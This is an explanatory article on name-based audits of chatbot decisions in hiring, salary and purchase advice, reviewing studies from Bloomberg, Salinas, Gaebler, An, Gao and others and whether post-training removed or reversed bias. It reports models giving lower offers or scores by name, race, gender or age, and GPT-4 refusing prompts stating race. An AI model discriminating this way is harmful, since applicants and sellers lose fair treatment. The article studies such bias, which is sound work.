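# Name-based audits of chatbot decisions in hiring and advice

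## How can changing a name reveal bias that a chatbot will not state?

A name-based audit tests for discrimination. Researchers submit the same material several times, changing only the name of the person it concerns, and compare the resulting decisions. Economists call this a correspondence experiment and have long used it to study employers. Since 2023, researchers have also used it to test large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies now use these models to screen job applicants, and people ask them what to offer for a car or what salary to propose.

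Researchers learn little by asking a chatbot directly about race. *What's in a Name* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) reports that when a prompt stated a hypothetical person's race, OpenAI's GPT-4 often refused to answer or ignored the rest of the prompt. A request about someone called Lakisha Washington conveys much the same information, since most American readers will assume she is a Black woman, but it looks like any other request.

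The refusals come from how developers train these systems. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Everything after that is post-training, including alignment training, which teaches the model to be helpful and to avoid harmful or biased output. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, regard this phase as key to avoiding openly discriminatory results, but warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. A model that has learned to decline questions about a group may still have learned associations with the names common in that group from its pre-training text.

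A model shows explicit bias when someone asks it directly about a group, and implicit bias when the bias appears in its associations or decisions though nobody has mentioned a group. The terms come from psychology, but for a chatbot "implicit" describes only how the bias is revealed and doesn't imply an unconscious mind.

### The steps of an audit

A name-based audit depends on its list of names. Most chatbot audits copy the experiment on employers in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to pick first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they took the person to be. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not hear those names as African-American,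 although the birth records marked both as distinctively so.

Chatbot audits can use the results of such surveys. Salinas and colleagues used 40 names on which Americans had agreed most in surveys by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, leaving out "Denzel Washington" because it is also the actor's name. Researchers can also ask the models they are auditing. Gaebler and colleagues asked for the race and gender of each invented applicant, and in most cases the models' answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

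The researchers then write the résumé or request and vary only the name and any pronouns that go with it. The schools, past employers, job description and wording of the instruction stay the same.

The auditor then repeats the test many times. A chatbot normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different salary figures. Salinas and colleagues therefore ran every combination of name and prompt 100 times. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, instead set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. They got a large sample by using thousands of different job postings. With either method, the auditor finally averages the outcomes for each group of names and compares the averages.

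Ordinary hiring records could not support the same conclusion. Black and white applicants in a real pool differ in experience, schooling and other ways that the employer sees but the researcher does not, and any of these might explain a difference in outcomes. Some earlier studies sent trained pairs of Black and white actors to job interviews. But as Bertrand and Mullainathan point out, two people never match completely. The actors also knew what the study was about.

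Randomly assigning names to paper résumés deals with both problems. If chance decides whether a résumé carries the name Emily or Lakisha, each kind of name gets a similar mix of strong and weak résumés, so only the name can explain a systematic difference in employers' responses. With a chatbot, researchers can make an even tighter comparison by submitting the same résumé under both names, so that each résumé serves as its own control. An employer would notice the duplicate, but a model with no record of the earlier request cannot detect it.

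### Measuring the difference

Suppose a chatbot screens 1,000 résumés twice, once under white-sounding names and once under Black-sounding names. It selects 300 (30%) of the white-named copies and 270 (27%) of the Black-named copies. The callback gap is the difference between these rates, here 3 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 27/30, or 0.90. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, so this chatbot would pass.

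If the chatbot screens for a choosier employer and puts forward 10% of one group and 7% of the other, the callback gap is still 3 points, but the ratio falls to 0.70 and the chatbot fails. Both measures are valid. The gap measures how many interviews people lose, while the ratio compares one group's chances with the other's. When few applicants get through, a small gap can produce a low ratio.

Each résumé appears under both names, and most pairs are uninformative because both copies succeed or both fail. Suppose that in the first example 50 résumés got through only under the white name and 20 only under the Black name. The gap is again (50 − 20)/1,000, or 3 points. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether chance could easily produce such a split if the name made no difference. Here the test statistic is (|50 − 20| − 1)²/(50 + 20), or about 12. Chance alone would produce a value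 above 3.84 less than one time in twenty.

Regulators often apply the adverse impact ratio to real applicants without changing their names. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish such ratios. Gaebler and colleagues applied this ratio to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, after having it rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants when only a 5 counted as selection, though the estimates were imprecise, but did worse when a 4 was enough. At either cut-off, the ratio could reflect bias in the model or real differences between the applicants. Changing the names on otherwise identical applications separates these explanations.

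### What the test finds in human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They answered most advertisements with two stronger and two weaker résumés, giving one of each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, about one for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues express this as a callback gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. The adverse impact ratio is roughly 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. A white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience did, and a stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with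 Black-sounding names.

The largest modern version, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), found a smaller difference. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other, and left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones within 30 days, a gap of 2.1 percentage points and a ratio of about 0.92, well above four-fifths.

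An average gap can obscure large differences between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero because some companies favored men and others favored women. A chatbot audit can likewise miss bias if it pools tasks or models with opposite biases.

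Later papers do not always cite the 2.1-point gap. Gao and colleagues report 1.6 points and describe it as a gap within employers. In Kline and colleagues' tables, 1.6 points is the racial gap for a baseline applicant, a man under 40 whose résumé lists no club, pronouns or associate degree. The average across all applicants is 2.1. Adjusting for the employer should hardly change that average, because nearly every job received Black and white names in equal numbers. A chatbot with a gap of about 2 points therefore looks worse than human recruiters if the comparison uses 1.6, and about the same if it uses 2.1.

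### What a name signals

All these experiments measure only the effect of a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan explain in a footnote that they write of racial differences for ease of exposition, but that they vary how Black or white a name sounds. Names also correlate with the parents' income and education, and a Hispanic or Asian name may suggest a birthplace abroad or another first language. If a recruiter passed over Lakisha on the guess that she grew up poor, the audit would record the same gap as if the reason were her race.

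Both teams looked for signs that employers were reacting to social class rather than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each first name with the average education of mothers who gave that name, and found little relationship. They also varied applicants' addresses and found that a wealthier neighborhood raised callbacks, but no more for Black-named applicants than for white-named ones. That is hard to explain if employers were mainly marking Black names down for presumed poverty. Kline and colleagues compared individual first names within each race and gender group and detected no differences in contact rates. They conclude that the names mainly conveyed race and gender.

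This is reasonable evidence about recruiters, although failing to detect differences doesn't prove that none exist. It applies only partly to chatbots, because a language model may have learned associations with a particular name that no recruiter has, such as with a celebrity or a character in a novel. An audit that uses only a handful of names may measure those associations instead. Using more names reduces this risk.

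### Treatment and impact in US law

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and researchers disagree about which of them a name-based audit detects. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The clearest example is a policy that mentions the characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a rule does not mention race or sex but disproportionately disadvantages one group and lacks a sound justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the leading Supreme Court case, a power company required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company failed to show that a diploma was relevant to the job. The Constitution does not generally prohibit disparate impact, but certain federal and state laws prohibit it in employment, credit and housing.

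Salinas and colleagues argue that audits like theirs bear on disparate impact. The audits vary the name but never race itself, so a gap between names shows that the model responds to something correlated with race, as the diploma was. Whether the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination depends on whether it is justified, which will vary with the use. They add that some legal scholars disagree.

Kline and colleagues use much the same design and say that they measure disparate treatment. They use the name to change the race that an employer perceives, and in their view an employer who acts on perceived race has treated applicants differently because of it, whatever the motive.

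The disagreement is about whether names affect decisions through perceived race. That seems likely with human recruiters but is harder to establish with a chatbot, because a model that can report an applicant's probable race when asked may not use that information when it makes a decision. The more cautious reading of Salinas and colleagues therefore suits chatbots better. Even on that reading, an audit can miss a good deal of bias. Gaebler and colleagues call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact, because software that deleted every name before scoring would pass even if other details in the application still put one group at a disadvantage.

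An executive order of April 2025 told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. But private lawsuits continue. On June 22, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is common among large employers, must face discrimination claims in a proposed class action, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. That ruling concerned California law and disability. A federal claim of disparate impact on Black applicants was already going ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only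 at job qualifications. The judge has yet to decide whether applicants may sue as a class, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

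## What did the audits of the first chatbots find?

In the best-known early audit, Bloomberg journalists reported in March 2024 that OpenAI's GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, ranked equally qualified job applicants differently depending on their names. Academic audits from the same year disagreed on the direction of the bias, with some reporting a bias against Black applicants, others a bias in their favor, and others a penalty for Black men only. Most of these audits included the same model, GPT-3.5, which anyone could then use for free through ChatGPT.

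### Ranking résumés

Bloomberg's reporters drew up 800 names, 100 for each of eight groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women). For each of four jobs, they used GPT-4 to write eight résumés and edited them to have the same education, years of experience and last job title. They gave each résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the order, and asked GPT-3.5 to rank all eight against a real job posting from a Fortune 500 company. They did this about 1,000 times per job and tested GPT-4 as well.

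In Bloomberg's audit of GPT, the favored group varied across the four jobs tested. For a financial analyst post, GPT ranked the names of Asian women first more than twice as often as those of Black men, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, which describes the project. For a human resources post, GPT preferred women's names.

Aline Lerner objected in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* that the reporters had not checked whether chance could explain the differences. Lerner runs interviewing.io, a recruiting business that gives software engineers practice interviews and introduces the best performers to employers. She therefore has a commercial interest in showing that résumés are a poor guide to talent, but no obvious one in clearing ChatGPT of racism.

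Lerner applied a chi-squared test to the counts that Bloomberg had published. The test produces a p-value, the probability that a sorter picking at random would give results at least as uneven as those observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. For GPT-3.5, the p-value was close to zero for financial analysts and HR specialists, but 0.47 for software engineers and 0.22 for retail managers. For GPT-4, the results were not significant for any of the four jobs, although HR specialists came close at 0.06.

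Lerner's headline, "ChatGPT isn't racist", overstates the results in her own table, where GPT-3.5 failed the test on two of four jobs. The test covers eight groups defined by both race and gender, so the HR result may mostly reflect the preference for women. That explanation works less well for financial analysts, because Bloomberg found that Black Americans' names came first least often for that job.

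The software engineering result shows how easily chance can look like bias. With 1,000 rankings and eight groups, an unbiased model should rank each group first about 125 times. GPT-3.5 ranked Black women first 11% of the time, or about 110 times, which Bloomberg described as "36% less frequently than the best-performing group". Read literally, this means the best-performing group came first about 172 times, but then Lerner's test would have been significant. Her p-value makes sense if Bloomberg meant that the best-performing group came first 36% more often than Black women, or about 150 times.

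On those figures the adverse impact ratio is 110/150, or 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. The chi-squared statistic is the sum of each group's squared distance from 125, divided by 125. The two extreme groups contribute (15² + 25²)/125 = 6.8, and the other six add little if they are near 125. A fair sorter would average 7 and exceed 14.1 only one time in twenty, so this result is within the range expected by chance.

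A fair sorter would fail the four-fifths rule in about 65% of such experiments. Among eight groups, chance alone typically gives the lowest group about 109 first places and the highest about 141, a ratio of 0.77. The rule compares these two extremes, which lie further apart when there are more groups.

These results don't prove that GPT-3.5 treated software engineers equally. If the same shares had appeared in 10,000 rankings, the statistic would have been about 68, far beyond what chance produces. Lerner concedes in a footnote that a larger sample might reveal bias. She adds that Black applicants lost fewer percentage points in Bloomberg's data (1.5) than with human recruiters in the study by Kline and colleagues (2.1). But the chatbot's gap is larger as a proportion, at roughly 12% against 8%, because an even share of first places is only 12.5%, while employers contacted about 25% of white-named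 applicants.

Lerner also had GPT-4 grade the LinkedIn profiles of several thousand engineers whose interview performance her company knew. The grades were barely better than guesses, and GPT-4 overrated people from top schools. A name-based audit cannot detect that preference because every copy of a résumé lists the same school.

### Advice with and without a reference figure

Salinas and colleagues asked for advice about a named person instead of a ranking. Haim led the first version of their paper in 2024, and the team revised it in January 2025. They covered 14 situations: buying a bicycle, car or house from someone; predicting a chess match, three elections and the rankings of athletes in four sports; and making a salary offer for three jobs. They wrote three prompts for each situation. One gave no details, one added a description, and one added both the description and a numeric anchor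 (a figure, such as a market price or prior salary, that the model could base its answer on). With 42 prompts, 40 names and 100 repeats, they collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4.

In the bicycle prompt, the user wants to buy a bicycle from a named person and asks what to offer first, so a low suggestion hurts the seller. With no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an average of $226 when the seller was a white man and $61 when the seller was a Black woman. When the prompt identified the bicycle as a 2021 Trek Verve 3 Disc, the averages were $351 and $336. When it also included a guide price of $500, they were $396 and $393.

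The table gives GPT-4's average answers for Black names and then white names in five of the situations.

| Situation | No details | Description | Description and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Offer for a house | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
| Rank among 100 new basketball players | 46th / 48th | 16th / 22nd | 45th / 45th |
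| Chance of winning a city council seat | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 45% / 52% |
| Salary offer to a lawyer | $81,662 / $81,135 | $67,228 / $69,338 | $129,462 / $129,122 |

More detail in the prompt did not always reduce racial gaps. With no details about the house, GPT-4 suggested similar offers whether the seller had a name associated with Black or white people. When the prompt described a three-bedroom house in Austin, Texas, GPT-4 suggested offering almost $27,000 less to sellers with Black-associated names. Some answers included the stereotyped assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

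Basketball was the only scenario that consistently favored Black names. The researchers expected this, as they had chosen the sport to test whether GPT-4 would reproduce a stereotype that benefits Black people. The result suggests that GPT-4 drew on whatever association fitted the question, rather than disfavoring Black names in general.

Numeric anchors removed nearly all of the differences, but some anchors almost supplied the answer. When the prompt added that similar athletes had ranked between 40th and 50th, GPT-4 answered 45th every time, in all four sports. Campaign funds are a much weaker guide to a candidate's chance of winning. When the city council prompt mentioned that the candidate had raised $300,000, a seven-point gap appeared where there had been none. An anchor may therefore prevent differences only when the model can turn it into an answer with little judgment.

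The salary gaps were much smaller than the bicycle gaps. Average offers to Black and white candidates differed by no more than about 3%, sometimes in favor of Black candidates and sometimes of white ones. For example, when the prompt gave no details, GPT-4 suggested about 2% more for Black software developers than for white ones. The largest differences were for lawyers described as having three years' experience. White men were offered $71,715 and Black women $64,370, about 10% less. Gender accounted for most of that gap, since women's names lowered the offer by about $5,200 and Black names by about $2,100.

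Salinas and colleagues conclude that the advice systematically disadvantages women and racial minorities. For race, their purchase prompts support this better than their salary prompts do. The biggest gaps came from the least realistic requests, in which the user insists on a number without saying anything about the bicycle, though a real buyer would normally know what was for sale.

Every Black first name came with the surname Washington and every white one with Becker, so the design cannot distinguish a reaction to race from a reaction to the surname itself, however many first names it includes. The researchers chose these surnames because others gave a weaker signal of race.

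### Scoring résumés and inventing them

Bloomberg's work inspired *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which examined GPT-3.5 more closely. Two Bloomberg journalists helped design the test. The team took one résumé for each of ten occupations, from cashier to chief executive, and had university careers advisers check them. They put each of 32 names on every résumé, using four names for each combination of gender and four racial groups. One prompt asked GPT-3.5 to rate the résumé from 1 to 100, another asked how likely it would be to invite the candidate to an interview, and a third asked how likely it would be to hire them. Repeating each test 50 times produced 48,000 scores.

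When the prompt asked for a rating, Asian names scored 1.14 points lower than white names, Black names 0.91 lower and Hispanic names 0.75 lower. These differences were statistically significant. The interview and hiring prompts produced no significant differences by race. Women's names scored about 0.3 points lower than men's on the interview prompt, but the difference was just short of significance.

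A gap of one point could decide between two candidates who are nearly tied, but would change nothing for one far from an employer's cut-off. The sample of names was also small, and one of the four for Black men, Jermaine Jackson, is the name of a member of the Jackson 5.

Armstrong and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 only a name and asked it to write a résumé for someone applying for a job in the United States. They collected ten résumés per name, 320 in all, and coded them by hand. Stereotypes were much easier to see in these résumés. Women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than men's. GPT-3.5 gave most engineering and computing jobs to men, especially Asian men, and gave no engineering jobs to anyone with a Black name.

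GPT-3.5 also tended to present Asian and Hispanic applicants as immigrants, although the researchers had picked names unlikely to suggest this. Fifteen of the 80 résumés for Asian names listed work or education in Asia, and some for Hispanic names listed both work and education in Mexico. One Hispanic woman's résumé listed a green card. No résumé for a Black or white name mentioned work or study abroad. The phrase "in the United States" may have made GPT-3.5 more likely to invent foreign applicants, but every prompt included it.

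Armstrong and colleagues argue that asking the model to invent résumés reveals biases that stay hidden when it only scores them. That is plausible, but the name matters more in one task than the other. A model scoring a résumé can use the applicant's skills and experience, but when it invents one, it has to infer them from the name. The bicycle prompt with no details likewise leaves the model to rely on the name. Neither result shows how the model would treat an applicant whose full record it can read.

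### Audits that favored women or minorities

Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern using full application records, each with a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's interview answers. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models.

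The researchers tested whether this pattern in GPT-3.5 would disappear if they changed the prompts. They reworded the instructions by translating them into another language and back, left out the interviews, and told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The model still favored women and minorities. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the team says the models slightly favor these groups and suspects that post-training is the cause.

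The researchers also tested a popular remedy, hiding names from the model. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications and recalculated the adverse impact ratios, the ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained, perhaps because of the jobs the applicants had held or the way they spoke.

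At a cut-off of 4, the real Black and Hispanic applicants did worse than the white ones, even though GPT-3.5 rated the same application higher under a Black or Hispanic name. Differences in the rest of the applications evidently outweighed the advantage from the name.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They generated the résumés by randomly combining education, work experience and skills from real-world distributions, then randomly assigned names. Compared with similar résumés with white men's names, those with Black women's names scored 0.38 points higher, those with white women's names scored 0.22 higher, and those with Black men's names scored 0.30 lower.

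Across both genders, Black names scored 0.07 points lower than white names, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. The gap was small because the advantage for Black women nearly canceled the penalty for Black men.

These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average loss of 0.30 points is the same as about one Black man in 16 dropping a full five points. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get through. Compared with similar white men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get through, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and white women 1.4 points more likely. The adverse impact ratio between Black men and Black women would be roughly 0.91, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule.

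An and colleagues got similar results when they added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without a statement about equal opportunity. They caution that their standardized résumés are simpler than real ones and that the findings may not extend to senior jobs. The journal version, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), adds GPT-4o and models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers write that all five models favored women and most penalized Black men.

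### Why GPT-3.5 received different verdicts

GPT-3.5 appears in all five audits, so differences between companies' models can't fully explain these disagreements. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two more résumé studies that tested identical versions of GPT-3.5. The first found extensive racial and gender bias, while the second found neither but found discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the second study may have missed small differences because it recorded only yes-or-no answers.

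The job explains part of the variation. Bloomberg's results changed from one posting to another, and Gaebler and colleagues studied only teachers. But An and colleagues found much the same pattern in jobs with many women and in jobs with few. The wording of the prompt matters too, as the three prompts in *The Silicon Ceiling* show, yet Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt several times without reversing the result. The audits also used different names, and at least two of them used different releases of GPT-3.5. With so many differences between the audits, comparing the papers cannot isolate the cause of the variation.

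Most of the measured effects in hiring are small, and small effects can reverse more easily than large ones when researchers change the task. There is fairly strong evidence that GPT-3.5 responded to names, but only weak evidence that it consistently favored one race. Women did better in the two largest sets of scored applications, but not in the interview scores that Armstrong and colleagues collected or in GPT-3.5's salary suggestions for lawyers.

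| Audit | What GPT-3.5 did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, as reanalyzed by Lerner | Ranked eight résumés for each of four jobs | Significantly uneven for financial analysts and HR specialists; consistent with chance for software engineers and retail managers |
| Salinas and colleagues | Suggested salaries for three jobs | White names 0.3% to 2.3% higher without a numeric anchor; almost no gap with one |
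| Armstrong and colleagues | Scored résumés for ten occupations from 1 to 100 | White names about one point higher on one prompt of three; no significant racial gap on the others |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Women and minorities moderately higher |
| An and colleagues | Scored résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100 | Women higher than white men; Black men 0.30 points lower |

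## Did alignment training remove the bias, reverse it or hide it?

Most chatbots from 2024 onward show little racial bias in name-based audits of hiring, or slightly favor Black applicants. Alignment training may have removed a bias that models learned in pre-training. It may have overcorrected, so that models now favor groups they once disfavored. Or it may have taught models to avoid bias only where race is obvious, leaving hidden bias where race is less obvious.

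If training removed the bias, the base model should show a gap between groups that the finished model doesn't show on any test. If training reversed it, the two models should favor different groups. If training hid it, the finished model should show little bias when race is obvious and more when the cue is subtle. An audit of the finished model can measure its current gap, but a comparison with the base model is needed to learn how training changed it.

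### An early sign of reversal

Anthropic found signs of a reversal in its own model, Claude 2. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or go on a date. A "yes" always benefited the person. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender and measured how likely Claude 2 was to answer "yes".

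When the prompt stated race and gender, Claude 2 favored women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men. When a name implied race instead, the advantage for non-white people was much smaller, and for Black people it was not statistically significant. Both versions of the prompt stated age, and Claude 2 disfavored people over 60.

Simple instructions removed most of these differences. Tamkin and colleagues scored each difference in log odds, where a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Telling Claude 2 that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%. The decisions otherwise stayed much the same.

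The researchers could only speculate about the cause. The people who rated Claude's answers during training may have had different preferences from the median US voter, or Claude may have overgeneralized from training prompts meant to counteract racism and sexism. In either case, alignment training would have reversed the bias, but the researchers did not test a base model. The weaker effect of names also fits the explanation that training hid the bias, since a model that adjusts its answers when it detects race might adjust less when the cue is weaker.

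### Fourteen models on the same test

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models from eight developers to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to calling back an applicant for an entry-level job. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the applicant had a Black or a white name. A second test of 13 models compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs.

The table gives the callback gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means white or male names got more callbacks, and a negative gap means Black or female names did. Gaps in parentheses are not statistically significant.

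| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| gpt-oss-120b | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
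| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored white names and men's names. No later model significantly favored white or men's names. Nine of them favored Black names, though the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast lose significance after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no race or gender gap.

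These gaps depend only on pairs in which one applicant got a callback and the other didn't. For GPT-3.5, that was 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It called back only the white-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so the callback gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If race made no difference, each count would rarely be more than about 40 away from 698.

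Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini split 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5 did, but almost evenly, with 871 going to the white name and 904 to the Black name. It may have responded to particular names without favoring either race overall. Some of the splits may also be random, since a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero.

The gap in percentage points also doesn't account for how selective each model was. GPT-3.5 approved 91% of profiles, so its adverse impact ratio was about 0.98, even though it rejected profiles with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names. Claude 3 Haiku approved only 25%. Its gender gap implies callback rates of about 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.79, which just fails the four-fifths rule.

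In the race test, gpt-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants, but in the gender test it called back 45%. The gap looks odd because the prompt was the same and the profiles were similar. Gao and colleagues do not explain it.

They suggest that successive rounds of post-training first reversed the bias and then moved models toward neutrality. Their data cannot establish this, because GPT-3.5 is their only example of the earlier stage, and other audits of it reached conflicting conclusions. GPT-3.5 had already been through alignment training, so they are comparing an older chatbot with newer ones, which also differ in size and pre-training data. Two Llama models from the same company, both from 2024, had gaps of −3.01 and −0.16.

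The researchers also point out that models favoring Black names tend to favor women's names, as they would if one training process had shifted both. But this correlation depends on including GPT-3.5. Among the 12 later models with results for both race and gender, it is about −0.07, which is practically zero.

The team tested GPT-5.4-mini with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the model's neutral result may not hold when reasoning is on.

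### Different questions, different directions

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that newer models favor women. The researchers took 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and, for each one, asked six mid-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. They write in the abstract that most models tend to favor men, but in their results three of the six favored women.

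| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |

The candidates had no names or résumés. The prompt called them "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", which states their gender, so this is closer to a test of explicit bias than to a name-based audit. The order of the two titles also had a large effect. Ministral almost always chose the man in one order and the woman in the other, so its 1.4% is weak evidence about gender bias.

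The differences between jobs are more informative, because a model can choose men and women equally often overall and still choose them for different work. Llama 3.1, whose overall rate barely changed with the order, chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of jobs in personal care. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women half the time. Five of the six models then chose women for jobs with lower advertised pay than the jobs they chose men for, by about 9% to 57%.

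The direction of the bias can also depend on what the user asks about the same applicant. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put men's and women's names, or neutral names with pronouns, on 120 real résumés and tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired and usually received higher ratings for their qualifications, but most models offered them lower pay. The pay gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries.

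Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when they risk giving a biased answer. If so, alignment training may have reversed the bias in the hiring decision without removing it from the salary. The team did not test base models, so this explanation remains a guess.

### The same models before and after post-training

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from 2025 or later, each from a different developer. Each prompt described a job and two applicants and asked which one to interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation year to signal an age of at most 35 or at least 45.

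The table gives the average effect of each signal on the applicant's chance of selection, in percentage points.

| Signal | Base models | Post-trained models | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name rather than white | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Woman's name rather than man's | +2.0 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Older rather than younger | −2.1 | −5.7 | −3.6 |

Two models account for nearly all of the apparent small reversal in the race result. The penalty for Black names fell from 7.1 points to 0.2 in Google's Gemma 3, and a 6.5-point penalty became a 1.0-point advantage in IBM's Granite 4. Without them, the average shift is close to zero. Five of the ten base models already slightly favored Black names, so pre-training had not produced a uniform bias for post-training to reverse.

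Even the two large changes, in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, are hard to interpret, because post-training both changed how these models treated names and taught them to do the task. The base versions responded very little to applicants' skills, while the post-trained versions responded strongly. The best reading of the race results is that post-training removed a bias in two models and had no consistent effect in the other eight.

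In these models, post-training slightly enlarged an existing preference for women, but this shift also depends partly on one model. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 went from favoring women by 3.3 points to favoring them by 9.8. Without it, the average shift falls from 1.1 points to 0.5, which is still statistically significant.

Age bias grew more consistently, increasing in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues could test versions of one of these models, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo, saved between the stages of post-training. Its penalty for older applicants rose from 5.1 points to 10.1 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and changed little afterward. Olmo also improved most at matching applicants' skills to the job during this stage. The bias may therefore be a side effect of learning to do the task, but one model is too few to establish this.

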